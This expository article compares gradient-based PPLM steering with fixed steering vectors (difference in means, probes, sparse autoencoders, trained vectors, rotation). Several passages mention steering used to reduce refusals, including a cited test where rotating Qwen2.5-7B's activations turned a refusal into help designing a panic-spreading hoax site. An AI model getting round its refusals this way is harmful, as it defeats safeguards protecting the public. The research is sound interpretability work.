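# Fixed concept directions in neural network activations, compared with steering computed for each input

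## Two ways to steer a model: a gradient for each input or one stored direction

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by altering some of the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to the next word. They leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. People may use them to make the tone warmer, steer the text toward a particular topic, or reduce insults or refusals. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares these techniques with two more familiar ways of adapting a model, fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input text.

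There are two main ways to steer a model by changing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. One method calculates a new change for each text, or even each new word, to find the one that would most increase the desired property. The other calculates a single change in advance, stores it, and applies it every time. The stored change takes far less computation, but whether it works well enough depends on how the model represents concepts such as "positive" or "true" in its activations.

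### Inside the model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of the model's vocabulary, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has an identifying number, which is used to look up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table. In Braun's illustration, the token "cat" has the number 1777, and its vector starts with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. Each vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises it based on the surrounding text, so the vector for "bank" comes out differently in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities. The program uses these to draw one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

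Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the transformer design makes steering easy. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, then, the vector is the sum of the original table entry and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and they note that whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. An experimenter can therefore add another vector partway through the model, and the later layers will process it just as they process the output of any earlier layer.

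An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, an activation in the residual stream has 1,600 numbers.

The history below also involves attention, the mechanism layers use to move information between tokens. At each position, the layer multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value goes to the current position. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same from one step to the next, so programs store them to avoid computing them again.

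Activations are vectors, so we can treat them as arrows in a space of 1,600 dimensions and compare them geometrically. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), it is 3. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 5 and 1, which gives 0.6. It measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths, and ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

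A concept, or attribute, is a property of the text or of the model's behaviour: sentiment, truth, refusal. To find out where a model keeps one, researchers often collect contrast pairs, two inputs that match except that one shows the concept and the other does not. "I am happy today" and "I am not happy today" would do for sentiment. With activations from many labelled inputs they can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses one weighted sum:

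p(a|h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probability that attribute a is present.

The gradient, written ∇ log p(a|h), is a list of how fast log p(a|h) changes when each entry of h alone is changed very slightly. It has as many entries as h, and it points in the direction in which the probability of the attribute rises fastest. A backward pass computes all 1,600 rates at once by using the chain rule of calculus to work back through the computation from its result to its inputs.

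### The two formulas

Each approach now fits on one line. Write h′ for the activation after steering and α for the steering coefficient, the number that sets the strength of the push. With a stored direction the rule is

h′ = h + αv

and v is the same for every input. With a gradient for each input it is

h′ = h + α ∇ log p(a|h)

and the program recomputes the second term for each h, often several times over.

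A clean example of the first rule is Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced. They ran a model once on the word "Love" and once on the word "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer, and kept the difference. Then they multiplied it by a coefficient and added it while the model continued other prompts. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model went on to an insult. The steered one went on to a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues compute the vector before the model processes any user's prompt, and they liken it to a bias term, the constant that an ordinary network layer adds to its output whatever the input. (One contrast pair is the barest recipe. Others average over hundreds of pairs or take the weights of a probe.)

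A constant offset is the same for every text, so it adds as much positivity to a glowing review as to a complaint. The gradient rule uses more computation to adapt the change to each text, since the slope of log p(a|h) depends on h.

### Plug and Play Language Models

Steering with a gradient for each input came before steering with a stored direction. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) published the gradient method, PPLM, in *Plug and Play Language Models*. They used it on GPT-2 medium, a 345-million-parameter model that continued a user's text and had not been trained to follow instructions. Turner and colleagues call PPLM an early antecedent of their own method. PPLM is now of historical interest, but the paper describes gradient steering completely, and its experiments separate the effect of the gradients from the effect of selecting among samples.

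A language model gives p(x), the probability of a text x. Someone who wants cheerful text needs p(x|a), the probability of x given the attribute a. In 2019 the usual ways to get it required heavy training. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, was trained from scratch to follow about fifty control codes placed before the text, and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with human feedback for one attribute at a time. Dathathri and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule, by which p(x|a) is proportional to p(a|x) times p(x). The language model already supplies p(x), so they only needed to add an attribute model for p(a|x), which scores how well a text shows the attribute and can be tiny.

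They used two kinds. The first is a list of words on a topic, which needs no training. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model assigns to the listed words as the next token. The second is a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. It averages the model's last-layer activations over the text so far and computes one weighted sum per class. They trained the sentiment classifier on film reviews.

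To produce one token, PPLM starts with an ordinary forward pass and scores the outcome with the attribute model. A backward pass then gives the gradient of that score with respect to the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens. (PPLM edits these, not the residual stream itself, so the one-line formula above is a simplification of it.) The program moves the keys and values a small way along the gradient, and repeats. If H stands for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the accumulated change, which starts at zero, each update is

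ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, taken separately for each layer, and γ controls how much the update depends on that length. In the sentiment experiments γ was 1, so every step was equally long and the text determined only its direction. Dathathri and colleagues made three updates per token for most of their word-list runs and ten for sentiment. After the last update, the model runs forward once more with the edited keys and values, and the program draws the next token from the ten most probable. The procedure then starts again for the following token.

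Dathathri and colleagues edit the keys and values because a transformer's later predictions depend on the earlier text only through them. They describe the edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

The classifier's score depends on which token comes next, and sampling a token is not differentiable, a problem the word lists did not have. The program instead fed the model a blend of all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability. The blend only approximates a real token, but gradients can pass through it. The word lists needed a different adjustment, because a passage about science should contain some scientific words but not one at every position. The program therefore took smaller steps where the listed words were already improbable, and it edited only the five most recent tokens.

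An unchecked gradient soon leads to gibberish that scores well with the attribute model. PPLM has two guards against this. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another; the program adds it to the objective, with a small weight of 0.01, so that each update also pulls the steered predictions back towards the unsteered ones. The second acts on the output. The program draws each token from a mixture of the two distributions, proportional to

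p_steered^0.9 × p_unsteered^0.1

with the first exponent somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95 depending on the task.

An optional final step uses no gradient. The program generates ten continuations, discards any that are repetitive, and keeps the one the attribute model scores highest. This reranking works just as well on an unsteered model, so it is the natural baseline for judging the gradients.

### What the gradients achieved

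Dathathri and colleagues tested four variants: plain GPT-2, reranking only, gradients only, and both together. For topics, they used seven word lists (science, military, legal, computers, space, politics, religion) and twenty openings, with 420 samples per variant. For sentiment, they used fifteen openings, such as "The potato" and "The country", with 45 samples each for very positive and very negative text. Human annotators compared the samples in pairs for topic or sentiment, three people to a pair, and rated each sample's fluency from 1 to 5.

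| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic runs | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the first two topic figures. The caption to its table confirms the order above.)

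When steering toward topics, the gradients produced nearly all of the improvement and reduced fluency slightly. Reranking could do little because plain GPT-2 rarely wrote on the target topic. Only 4.4% of its samples were about military matters, for example, so most batches of ten would have contained few if any to choose from. Results still varied widely by topic. With gradients and reranking together, 69.4% of the politics samples were on topic, compared with 27.2% of the military ones.

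PPLM's push also affected words that were not on the topic's word list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word. A cruder baseline, weighted decoding, only raises the probability of the listed words at the output. It scored 35.7% on topic, against 47.8% for full PPLM in the same comparison. This is decent evidence that editing the model's activations can draw on something about the topic beyond its word list.

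The results for sentiment are less favorable to gradients. Used alone, they produced the right sentiment in 39.6% of samples and lowered the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79. Picking the best of ten unsteered samples did about as well, at 41.5%, without reducing fluency. The gradients' effect was also uneven, raising the share of positive samples from 3.7% to 41.5% but the share of negative ones only from 34.8% to 37.8%. Combining the two methods gave the right sentiment in 73.7% of results, because the gradients shifted the whole range of samples and reranking then picked from a better batch. On a third classifier, for clickbait headlines, gradients alone slightly lowered the share, from 36.3% to 33.3%.

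These percentages can't be trusted to within a few points, because annotators judged samples side by side and a method's score depended on what it was compared with. Full PPLM scored 73.7% on sentiment when compared with its own variants, 70.0% with CTRL and 61.1% with weighted decoding. A separate sentiment classifier, trained on different film reviews, put the four variants in nearly the same order but much closer together, from 52.2% for plain GPT-2 to 78.8% for the full method.

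Steering worked well only within a narrow range of step sizes. With the opening "The potato" and the topic of science, a step size of 0.01 gave a paragraph about researchers and potato toxicity. At 0.1, the model repeated the word "experiment" until the sample ended. Dathathri and colleagues prevented much of this by steering only the first twenty tokens and then letting the model continue unsteered.

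Reversing the sign of the gradient steers the model away from an attribute. With a toxicity classifier, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The effect was less consistent on three ordinary one-word prompts that named ethnic or religious groups. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

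### A linear classifier whose push still varies

PPLM's sentiment classifier is linear. With two classes, the gradient at the classifier's own input always runs along the weight vector w, and only its length changes from text to text. If PPLM had edited that input, it would have added the same fixed direction for every text.

It edits the stored keys and values instead, and between these and the classifier lies much of the network. The path runs through attention proportions, nonlinear layers and the blend of possible next tokens, and all of them depend on the text. In symbols the gradient is

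∇ log p = (1 − p) Jᵀw

where J is the matrix of rates at which the classifier's input responds to each stored number, and Jᵀ is its transpose. The vector w never changes. J changes with every prompt and every token, and so the direction of the update changes as well. What makes PPLM input-dependent is the place of the edit, far upstream of a quite ordinary linear probe.

### The price of a backward pass at every token

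PPLM is slow because it makes ten updates for each token, and each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, timed it on GPT-2 XL at 3.116 seconds per token, about 52 times as long as the 0.060 seconds the plain model took. Each 256-token passage in their test would therefore take about thirteen minutes with PPLM and fifteen seconds without it. They were presenting a rival method, which reweights the next-token probabilities using a smaller language model and took 0.095 seconds per token, but the PPLM figure doesn't look surprising given the number of passes.

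Two of the researchers who developed PPLM soon tried to avoid its slow generation. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) wanted to steer a chatbot, whose users won't wait minutes for a reply. They used DialoGPT, which Microsoft researchers had trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. They first had PPLM generate replies with a given attribute offline, then trained a small add-on, called a residual adapter, to imitate those replies while the original weights stayed frozen. An adapter sits on top of each layer. It compresses the activation to a shorter vector, sets negative entries to zero, expands the result to full size and adds it to the activation. One set of adapters per attribute added less than 1.5% to the model's parameters.

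The adapters outperformed PPLM, the method they were trained to imitate. Madotto and colleagues scored the replies with separately trained classifiers, across six attributes such as negative sentiment, sport and business. The wanted attribute appeared in 32.9% of unsteered DialoGPT's replies, 49.5% of PPLM's and 70.0% of the adapters'. All three methods picked the best of ten candidates, so selection does not explain the gap. The adapters' replies also had lower perplexity than PPLM's (41.6 against 45.9), meaning that a standard language model assigned them higher probability, which researchers take as a rough sign of fluency. Human judges preferred the adapters for the wanted attribute and saw no significant difference in how human the replies sounded.

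The adapters' replies were less varied, though, and relied on a few words such as "horrible" and "terrible" for negative, and "wonderful" and "beautiful" for positive. When a speaker described a fake Christmas tree with coloured LED lights, PPLM's negative reply was that LEDs tend to fail. The adapter's reply called it "the absolute most boring thing", which would fit almost any message. This is only one pair of examples, but it suggests that replies may become less specific to the input when a trained adapter replaces a procedure that computes the steering for each input.

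Madotto and colleagues report 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.123 for the adapters on one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card. Madotto's doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast* (2021), repeats these numbers. The PPLM figure is hard to reconcile with the three seconds per token that Krause and colleagues measured on a larger model, since it means a twenty-token reply would take about fifty minutes. Different hardware and the ten candidates per reply may account for part of the gap. The factor of about fifty is the safer estimate.

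### What a stored direction saves, and what it assumes

An adapter is stored, but the change it makes to an activation h still depends on the input. It computes h′ = h + f(h), where f is a small learned function. If f is constant, this becomes h′ = h + αv, which is steering with a stored direction v.

That last simplification removes almost everything that remains of the cost. There is no backward pass and no classifier to run, only one vector addition at each position that the experimenter steers, and for GPT-2 XL the whole apparatus is a list of 1,600 numbers. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) puts the running cost of such methods at close to zero per token. The work moves to the preparation, because each new concept needs its own contrast pairs or its own training before anyone can use it. Later gradient methods have become much lighter than PPLM by differentiating only through a small classifier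 attached to the layer they edit. Even so, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, estimate that theirs takes several orders of magnitude more computation than a single addition. (An addition is an extremely low bar. Their classifier is minute beside the language models it steers, so the user may hardly notice.)

A stored direction, however, relies on assumptions that PPLM doesn't need. PPLM's gradient describes the surroundings of one activation and is discarded after one step, whereas a stored vector must work on activations from unforeseen prompts. Braun gives three conditions for this. The direction for a concept should be the same in every context, or else the vector that makes a film review kinder may do nothing for a legal letter. Moving further along it should strengthen the concept steadily, or else changing the coefficient won't reliably control the strength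 of the effect. It should also be at right angles to the directions of other concepts, or else steering one will disturb another. For example, he cites a case where pushing a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Braun regards these conditions as ideals that real models meet only in part, but he thinks that is often enough for steering to work.

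## How a single direction is computed

Every method for computing a fixed direction produces a vector with as many numbers as an activation, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that many steering experiments use. The methods differ in their starting examples and in what they optimise. Most use only recorded activations, but a few run the model with the vector applied and adjust the vector to make the model more likely to write the wanted text.

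### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest recipe takes the average activation with the concept, μ⁺, and the average without it, μ⁻, and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) bases its steering method, CAA, on the difference in means. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of contrasting prompts, but CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, so the peculiarities of any one pair mostly cancel out.

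The pairs are often multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in. In an example from Braun, the question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The model processes it once with the answer "(A" and once with "(B", and the experimenter records the activation at the letter each time. Everything before the letter is identical, so the difference between the two activations reflects the choice between patience and impatience, plus the letter itself. Experimenters therefore use each letter equally often for each behaviour.

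Although this method involves no training, the mean it produces has a smaller total squared distance to the separate pair differences than any other constant vector does.

The difference in means doesn't need paired texts, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark covering 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used unpaired texts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated 72 answers that included the concept, and the model they planned to steer generated 72 answers to other instructions. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each set. Because different models generated the two sets, the difference in means may reflect some of GPT-4o-mini's style as well as the concept.

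### Borrowing the weights of a classifier

A linear probe already contains a direction, its weight vector w, and an experimenter can steer with v = w. The usual way to train the probe is logistic regression. It needs activations with labels, y = 1 where the concept is present and y = 0 where it is absent, and it finds the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ], where p = σ(w·h + b)

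Logistic regression fits the weight vector w only to classify the training statements, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how this can make w a worse direction for steering. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. If the training statements vary in the unrelated feature, some of that variation appears as noise along the truth direction. Logistic regression improves its classification by tilting w away from the truth direction to cancel this noise.

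Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the same correction with a formula:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, a table of how much each entry of the activation varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the difference in means along directions where activations vary a lot within each class and stretches it along directions where they vary little. The resulting direction maximises the variance between the classes relative to the variance within them. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the same direction when data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

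The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from only a thousand recorded activations has no inverse unless it is adjusted, for example by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry.

### The direction of greatest variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It uses no labels and the direction's sign is arbitrary, so someone has to check which way means "more" of the concept. PCA finds the right direction only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the data. To make truth the largest source, Marks and Tegmark wrote true and false statements to a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the first two components visibly separated the true statements from the false ones.

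Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences between activations. In the AxBench version, the program splits the activations into random pairs, computes

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

for each pair, and takes the first principal component of the results. Dividing by the length stops a few large differences from dominating. But in balanced data about half of the random pairs join two examples of the same class, and their differences contain no information about the concept.

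### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simple example, activations have only two entries. Activations with the concept scatter around (1, 1), and an equal number without it scatter around (−1, −1). In both classes, the first entry has variance 4 (standard deviation 2) and the second has variance 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5). The entries are uncorrelated within each class, so the covariance matrix is diag(4, 0.25).

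The difference in means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). LDA divides each entry by its variance, which gives (2/4, 2/0.25) = (0.5, 8). The LDA direction has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the difference in means, an angle of about 41 degrees. The pooled data have a covariance matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1.25), so the first principal component from PCA is (0.97, 0.24), which lies mostly along the first, noisier axis.

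The table compares the directions as detectors using d′, which is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class, after both classes are projected onto the direction. Braun uses d′ to judge how well a direction separates real activations. The table also gives the share of points that the best cut-off would classify correctly if the noise is bell-shaped. The last column gives the point reached by moving 2.83 units, the length of (2, 2), along the direction from (−1, −1), the average without the concept.

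| Recipe | Direction | Separation (d′) | Classified correctly | Where the shift ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 2) | 1.94 | 83% | (1, 1) |
| Discriminant analysis | (0.5, 8) | 4.12 | 98% | (−0.82, 1.82) |
| First principal component | (0.97, 0.24) | 1.25 | 73% | (1.74, −0.31) |

LDA is by far the best detector, since it nearly ignores the noisy entry. As a shift it does worse. It hardly moves the first entry and pushes the second 1.6 standard deviations too far. The difference in means is a mediocre detector, but adding it to every activation without the concept reproduces the other class exactly, because here the two clusters have the same shape. PCA is poor at both. (AxBench applies PCA to the positive examples alone, which in this case would give (1, 0), pure noise.)

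The direction that best detects a concept may not be the shift from one class average to the other. How much this matters for steering depends on which entries the later layers use. If they take the concept only from the second entry, the LDA vector steers well.

Marks and Tegmark found a gap of this kind in a real model, Llama 2 13B. They computed directions from statements about cities, then added them to the model's activations while it labeled statements about the English meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The difference-in-means direction moved the model's output on false statements 77% of the way to its output on true ones. The logistic regression direction moved it only 13% of the way, although the two directions classified these statements about equally well. In the 70B model the figures were 58% and 55%, so the disadvantage of using a classifier's weights varies between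 models.

### Directions from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder yields thousands of directions at once, and nobody has to name a concept beforehand. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ, where fⱼ = σ(eⱼ·h + bⱼ)

In this formula, σ is an activation function that sets weak scores to zero. Training uses activations from ordinary unlabelled text and minimises the approximation error plus a penalty that keeps most of the fⱼ at zero. An automatic pipeline, usually built on another language model, then describes each entry in words, and the experimenter steers with the dⱼ whose description fits the intended concept.

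Each dictionary entry has one vector, eⱼ, for detecting the concept and another, dⱼ, for steering by writing the concept back into the activation. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing entries by how well each detected a concept in labelled text, which made detection much better but steering slightly worse. The dictionary may also have no entry for the concept.

### Training the vector on what the model writes

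The recipes so far never check what happens to the text when someone adds v. A supervised steering vector comes from training on exactly that. Take an instruction x and an example answer y that contains the concept, add v to the activations, and adjust v to minimise

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎; h ← h + v)

This is the usual language model training objective, but the model's weights are frozen and only v is trained. Like PPLM, the method needs backward passes through the model, but it needs them only during training.

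Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. It scores each token by aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·v) and, during training, adds v to the activations, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text. The loss is the one above plus a penalty on the scores outside the top k, so training favors a v that gives high scores to only a few tokens and makes the example answers likely when added. After training, v works like any other fixed direction, with a coefficient chosen by hand.

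Both methods learn only from answers that contain the concept. Reference-free preference steering (RePS), which Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, developed, compares two answers to the same instruction, an ordinary one, y, and one with the concept, yᶜ. With steering on, yᶜ should be the more likely:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; steered) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x; steered)

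The bars denote an answer's length in tokens, which the formula accounts for so that answers aren't penalized for being long. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y|x) − log p(yᶜ|x), with both log-probabilities taken from the unsteered model. If the ordinary answer y has a log-probability of −40 and the concept answer yᶜ has −100, β⁺ is 60, and training focuses on making the concept answer more likely.

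A second term trains the same vector to suppress the concept. It replaces the addition with an edit that deletes whatever part of the activation points along v:

h ← h − (max(0, h·v)/‖v‖²) v

With that part gone, the ordinary answer should win:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y | x; deleted) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; deleted)

β⁻ is defined like β⁺ with the two answers swapped, so it is usually just 1. Training then minimises the average of −[log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻)] over 72 such pairs of answers per concept.

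BiPO, an earlier preference method, measures each probability relative to the unsteered model, which tends to keep the steered model close to the original. Wu and colleagues call their method "reference-free" because it omits this comparison. They left it out because steering is often meant to produce answers the original model would almost never give, such as a reply to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

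### Choosing a layer and a token position

Each method produces a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose which one to use. The simplest approach is to test them all. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does this for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, adding each vector at the layer it came from. Middle layers usually work best. Braun uses layer 13 of 32, following earlier work, and notes that CAA vectors lose much of their effect when added far from the layer that produced them. Other researchers choose by comparing the vectors' geometry, for example by taking the vector most similar to those from other layers.

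Activations at different token positions contain different information, so the choice of position matters. Many experimenters use the last token of the prompt, since attention lets it gather information from everything before it. Marks and Tegmark instead tested which positions affected the model's verdict by replacing activations one at a time with those from a matching prompt. A statement's truth seemed to be represented at its final word and the punctuation after it. They chose the punctuation because activations at the final word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

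The experimenter also has to decide which tokens to steer. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and many trained vectors act on the prompt as well. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. This still affects later tokens, because the model uses the keys and values of those four tokens when it processes later ones, much as with PPLM's edits. It damaged other abilities far less than steering every token. On a short test of school arithmetic, Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, scored 93% unsteered, 9% with a vector added at every token and 68% with four-token steering.

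The four-token vectors had a weaker effect on the two Gemma models when prompts were about a thousand tokens long, but not on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for four tokens differs from the best one for the whole text, so the four-token vectors need their own training.

### Setting the coefficient

A difference in means has a natural scale, because a coefficient of 1 moves one class average to the other. Principal components and most probe weights don't, and AxBench rescales all of these directions, including the difference in means, to length 1. It then sets α to a trial factor multiplied by the concept's largest detection score in the evaluation data. For every concept, Wu and colleagues generated 140 answers, one for each of ten instructions at each of 14 factors, and had a language model grade them. They chose the best factor on five of the instructions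 and reported results on the other five. Larger factors always made the answers follow the instruction less well, and in the earlier layers they eventually weakened the concept too.

For trained vectors, the coefficient matters even during training. Bao and colleagues compare two ways of setting it for Gemma-2-2B, using AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. Vectors trained with the language-modelling objective scored 0.07 when the coefficient was fixed at 1 and 0.66 when it was sampled at random from a set of positive values, a technique introduced with RePS.

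Bao and colleagues trained α together with v, which raised the score to 0.74 and removed the need to search for α afterwards. It is difficult to keep the product αv at a sensible size while both factors change. Based on their analysis of very wide networks, they recommend starting the entries of v at around 1/√n and α at around √n, where n is the length of an activation, with the two learning rates in inverse proportion. These settings still need tuning, but only once per layer of a model instead of once per concept.

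### How many contrast pairs, and in what words

About 100 pairs are usually enough to compute a stable CAA vector. Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from random subsets of the pairs and compared each with the same behaviour's vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

A stable vector can still depend heavily on how the prompts are written. Braun tried seven prompt formats, which differed in whether the answer was filled in, whether an instruction came first and whether five worked examples came first. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86, depending on which two formats were compared. Yet on average the vectors from every format pushed answers the intended way, and no format was clearly best. Very different vectors can therefore have similar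 average effects, which casts some doubt on the idea that each behaviour has one true direction.

The choice of examples can also introduce a second concept into the vector. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, but it also pairs two closely associated names, so a vector computed from such statements may partly represent association. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements, which are false when the names are associated. In Llama 2 13B, this raised the effect of the difference in means on false statements from 77% to 85%. But when they combined "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones for the same purpose, the effect fell from 71% to 26%, which they call surprising.

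### Adding, projecting out and rotating

Once computed, v is usually added to the network's activations. Wu (2025) argues in *On representation steering* that the fact that this takes little computation is a weak reason to prefer a vector to a prompt, since a 100-token instruction adds well under 1% to the arithmetic once the context is a few thousand tokens long.

Addition can also overshoot when the concept is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the major limitations of CAA. In the two-dimensional example, the point (1, 1) already has the concept, and adding (2, 2) moves it to (3, 3), four standard deviations too far along the quiet axis.

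Projection removes the concept instead. With v̂ for v rescaled to length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

In the example, both class averages are at (0, 0) after projection. Projection has no coefficient to tune, but it can't remove only part of the component or push an activation towards the opposite of the concept. A related edit, clamping, sets the component along v̂ to the same fixed value for every activation.

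In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) proposed rotating activations instead. One reason was that activations get longer from layer to layer, so a coefficient that gives a strong push at one layer may have a negligible effect at a later one. They also argued that models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 apply RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward step, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling an activation doesn't change the result, so the input to the next step depends only on the activation's direction.

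Vu and Nguyen's method rotates the activation within a fixed plane that contains the concept direction and one other direction, and the user chooses the angle. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with a request to create a hoax website that spreads panic. At 20 degrees the model refused. At 100 degrees it offered only to describe a fictional example, at 200 degrees it began designing the site, and at 300 degrees it suggested a website about spotting misinformation. They also show that addition and projection are rotations when followed by a normalisation step. Addition is limited to less than 180 degrees, and projection is fixed at 90 degrees from the concept direction.

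### Separating angle from length

Rotation keeps the length of an activation constant, and Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether that is a good idea. They describe an activation by its length r (its norm) and its cosine similarity c to the concept direction v̂. If e is the unit vector along the rest of the activation, at right angles to v̂, then

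h = r(c v̂ + √(1 − c²) e)

The table compares six ways of applying the same difference in means. In it, γ is the target cosine, θ is the activation's original angle to v̂, and β multiplies the length.

| Operation | Steered activation | Length | Cosine to v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | h + αv̂ | changes | varies by token |
| Add, then restore the length | r(h + αv̂)/‖h + αv̂‖ | same | varies by token |
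| Add, with α set for each token | h + αv̂ | changes | γ |
| Rotate to a set cosine | r(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) e) | same | γ |
| Rotate by a set angle δ | r(cos θ′ v̂ + sin θ′ e), θ′ = max(θ − δ, 0) | same | varies by token |
| Rotate and rescale | βr(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) e) | β times as long | γ |

The experiments covered seven models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of each activation did about as well as probes given the full activation, while probes given only its length performed near chance. This supports the premise behind rotation, at least for these concepts.

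Keeping the activation's length constant was harmful when steering was strong. Rotating to a set cosine and adding with α set for each token give an activation exactly the same direction, but at high γ the rotation raised perplexity far more and reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions more. In the final comparison, rotating to a cosine of 0.7 and making the result 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the concept itself changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

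Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold, so strengthening a concept at constant length leaves less room for the rest. For example, suppose an activation starts at right angles to v̂ and steering raises its cosine with v̂ to 0.7. Addition leaves the original content intact and makes the activation 40% longer, whereas rotation keeps the length constant and shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. RMSNorm removes the difference in length, so the next step computes the same output either way. The model then adds that output to the residual stream, where it is larger relative to the original content after rotation than after addition.

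One result fits this account poorly. With a single α for all tokens, restoring the length after addition made little difference, although there too only the length changed. The study also steered at only one layer per model, three quarters of the way up. At a cosine of 0.7, a 20% increase in length gave the lowest perplexity in every run, but this was the largest increase tested, so the best length may be greater.

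## What must hold for one direction to work on every input

Every method for finding a fixed direction returns a vector, even when no single direction fits the concept. Conditions like Braun's require, for example, that the direction stay the same in every context. Researchers often defend such conditions with evidence for something else, usually that a probe classifies activations well. This section distinguishes five assumptions.

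| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Separability | Some weights w and constant b make w·h + b positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent |
| Constant shift | Adding the concept to a text moves the activation in the same direction, whatever else the text contains |
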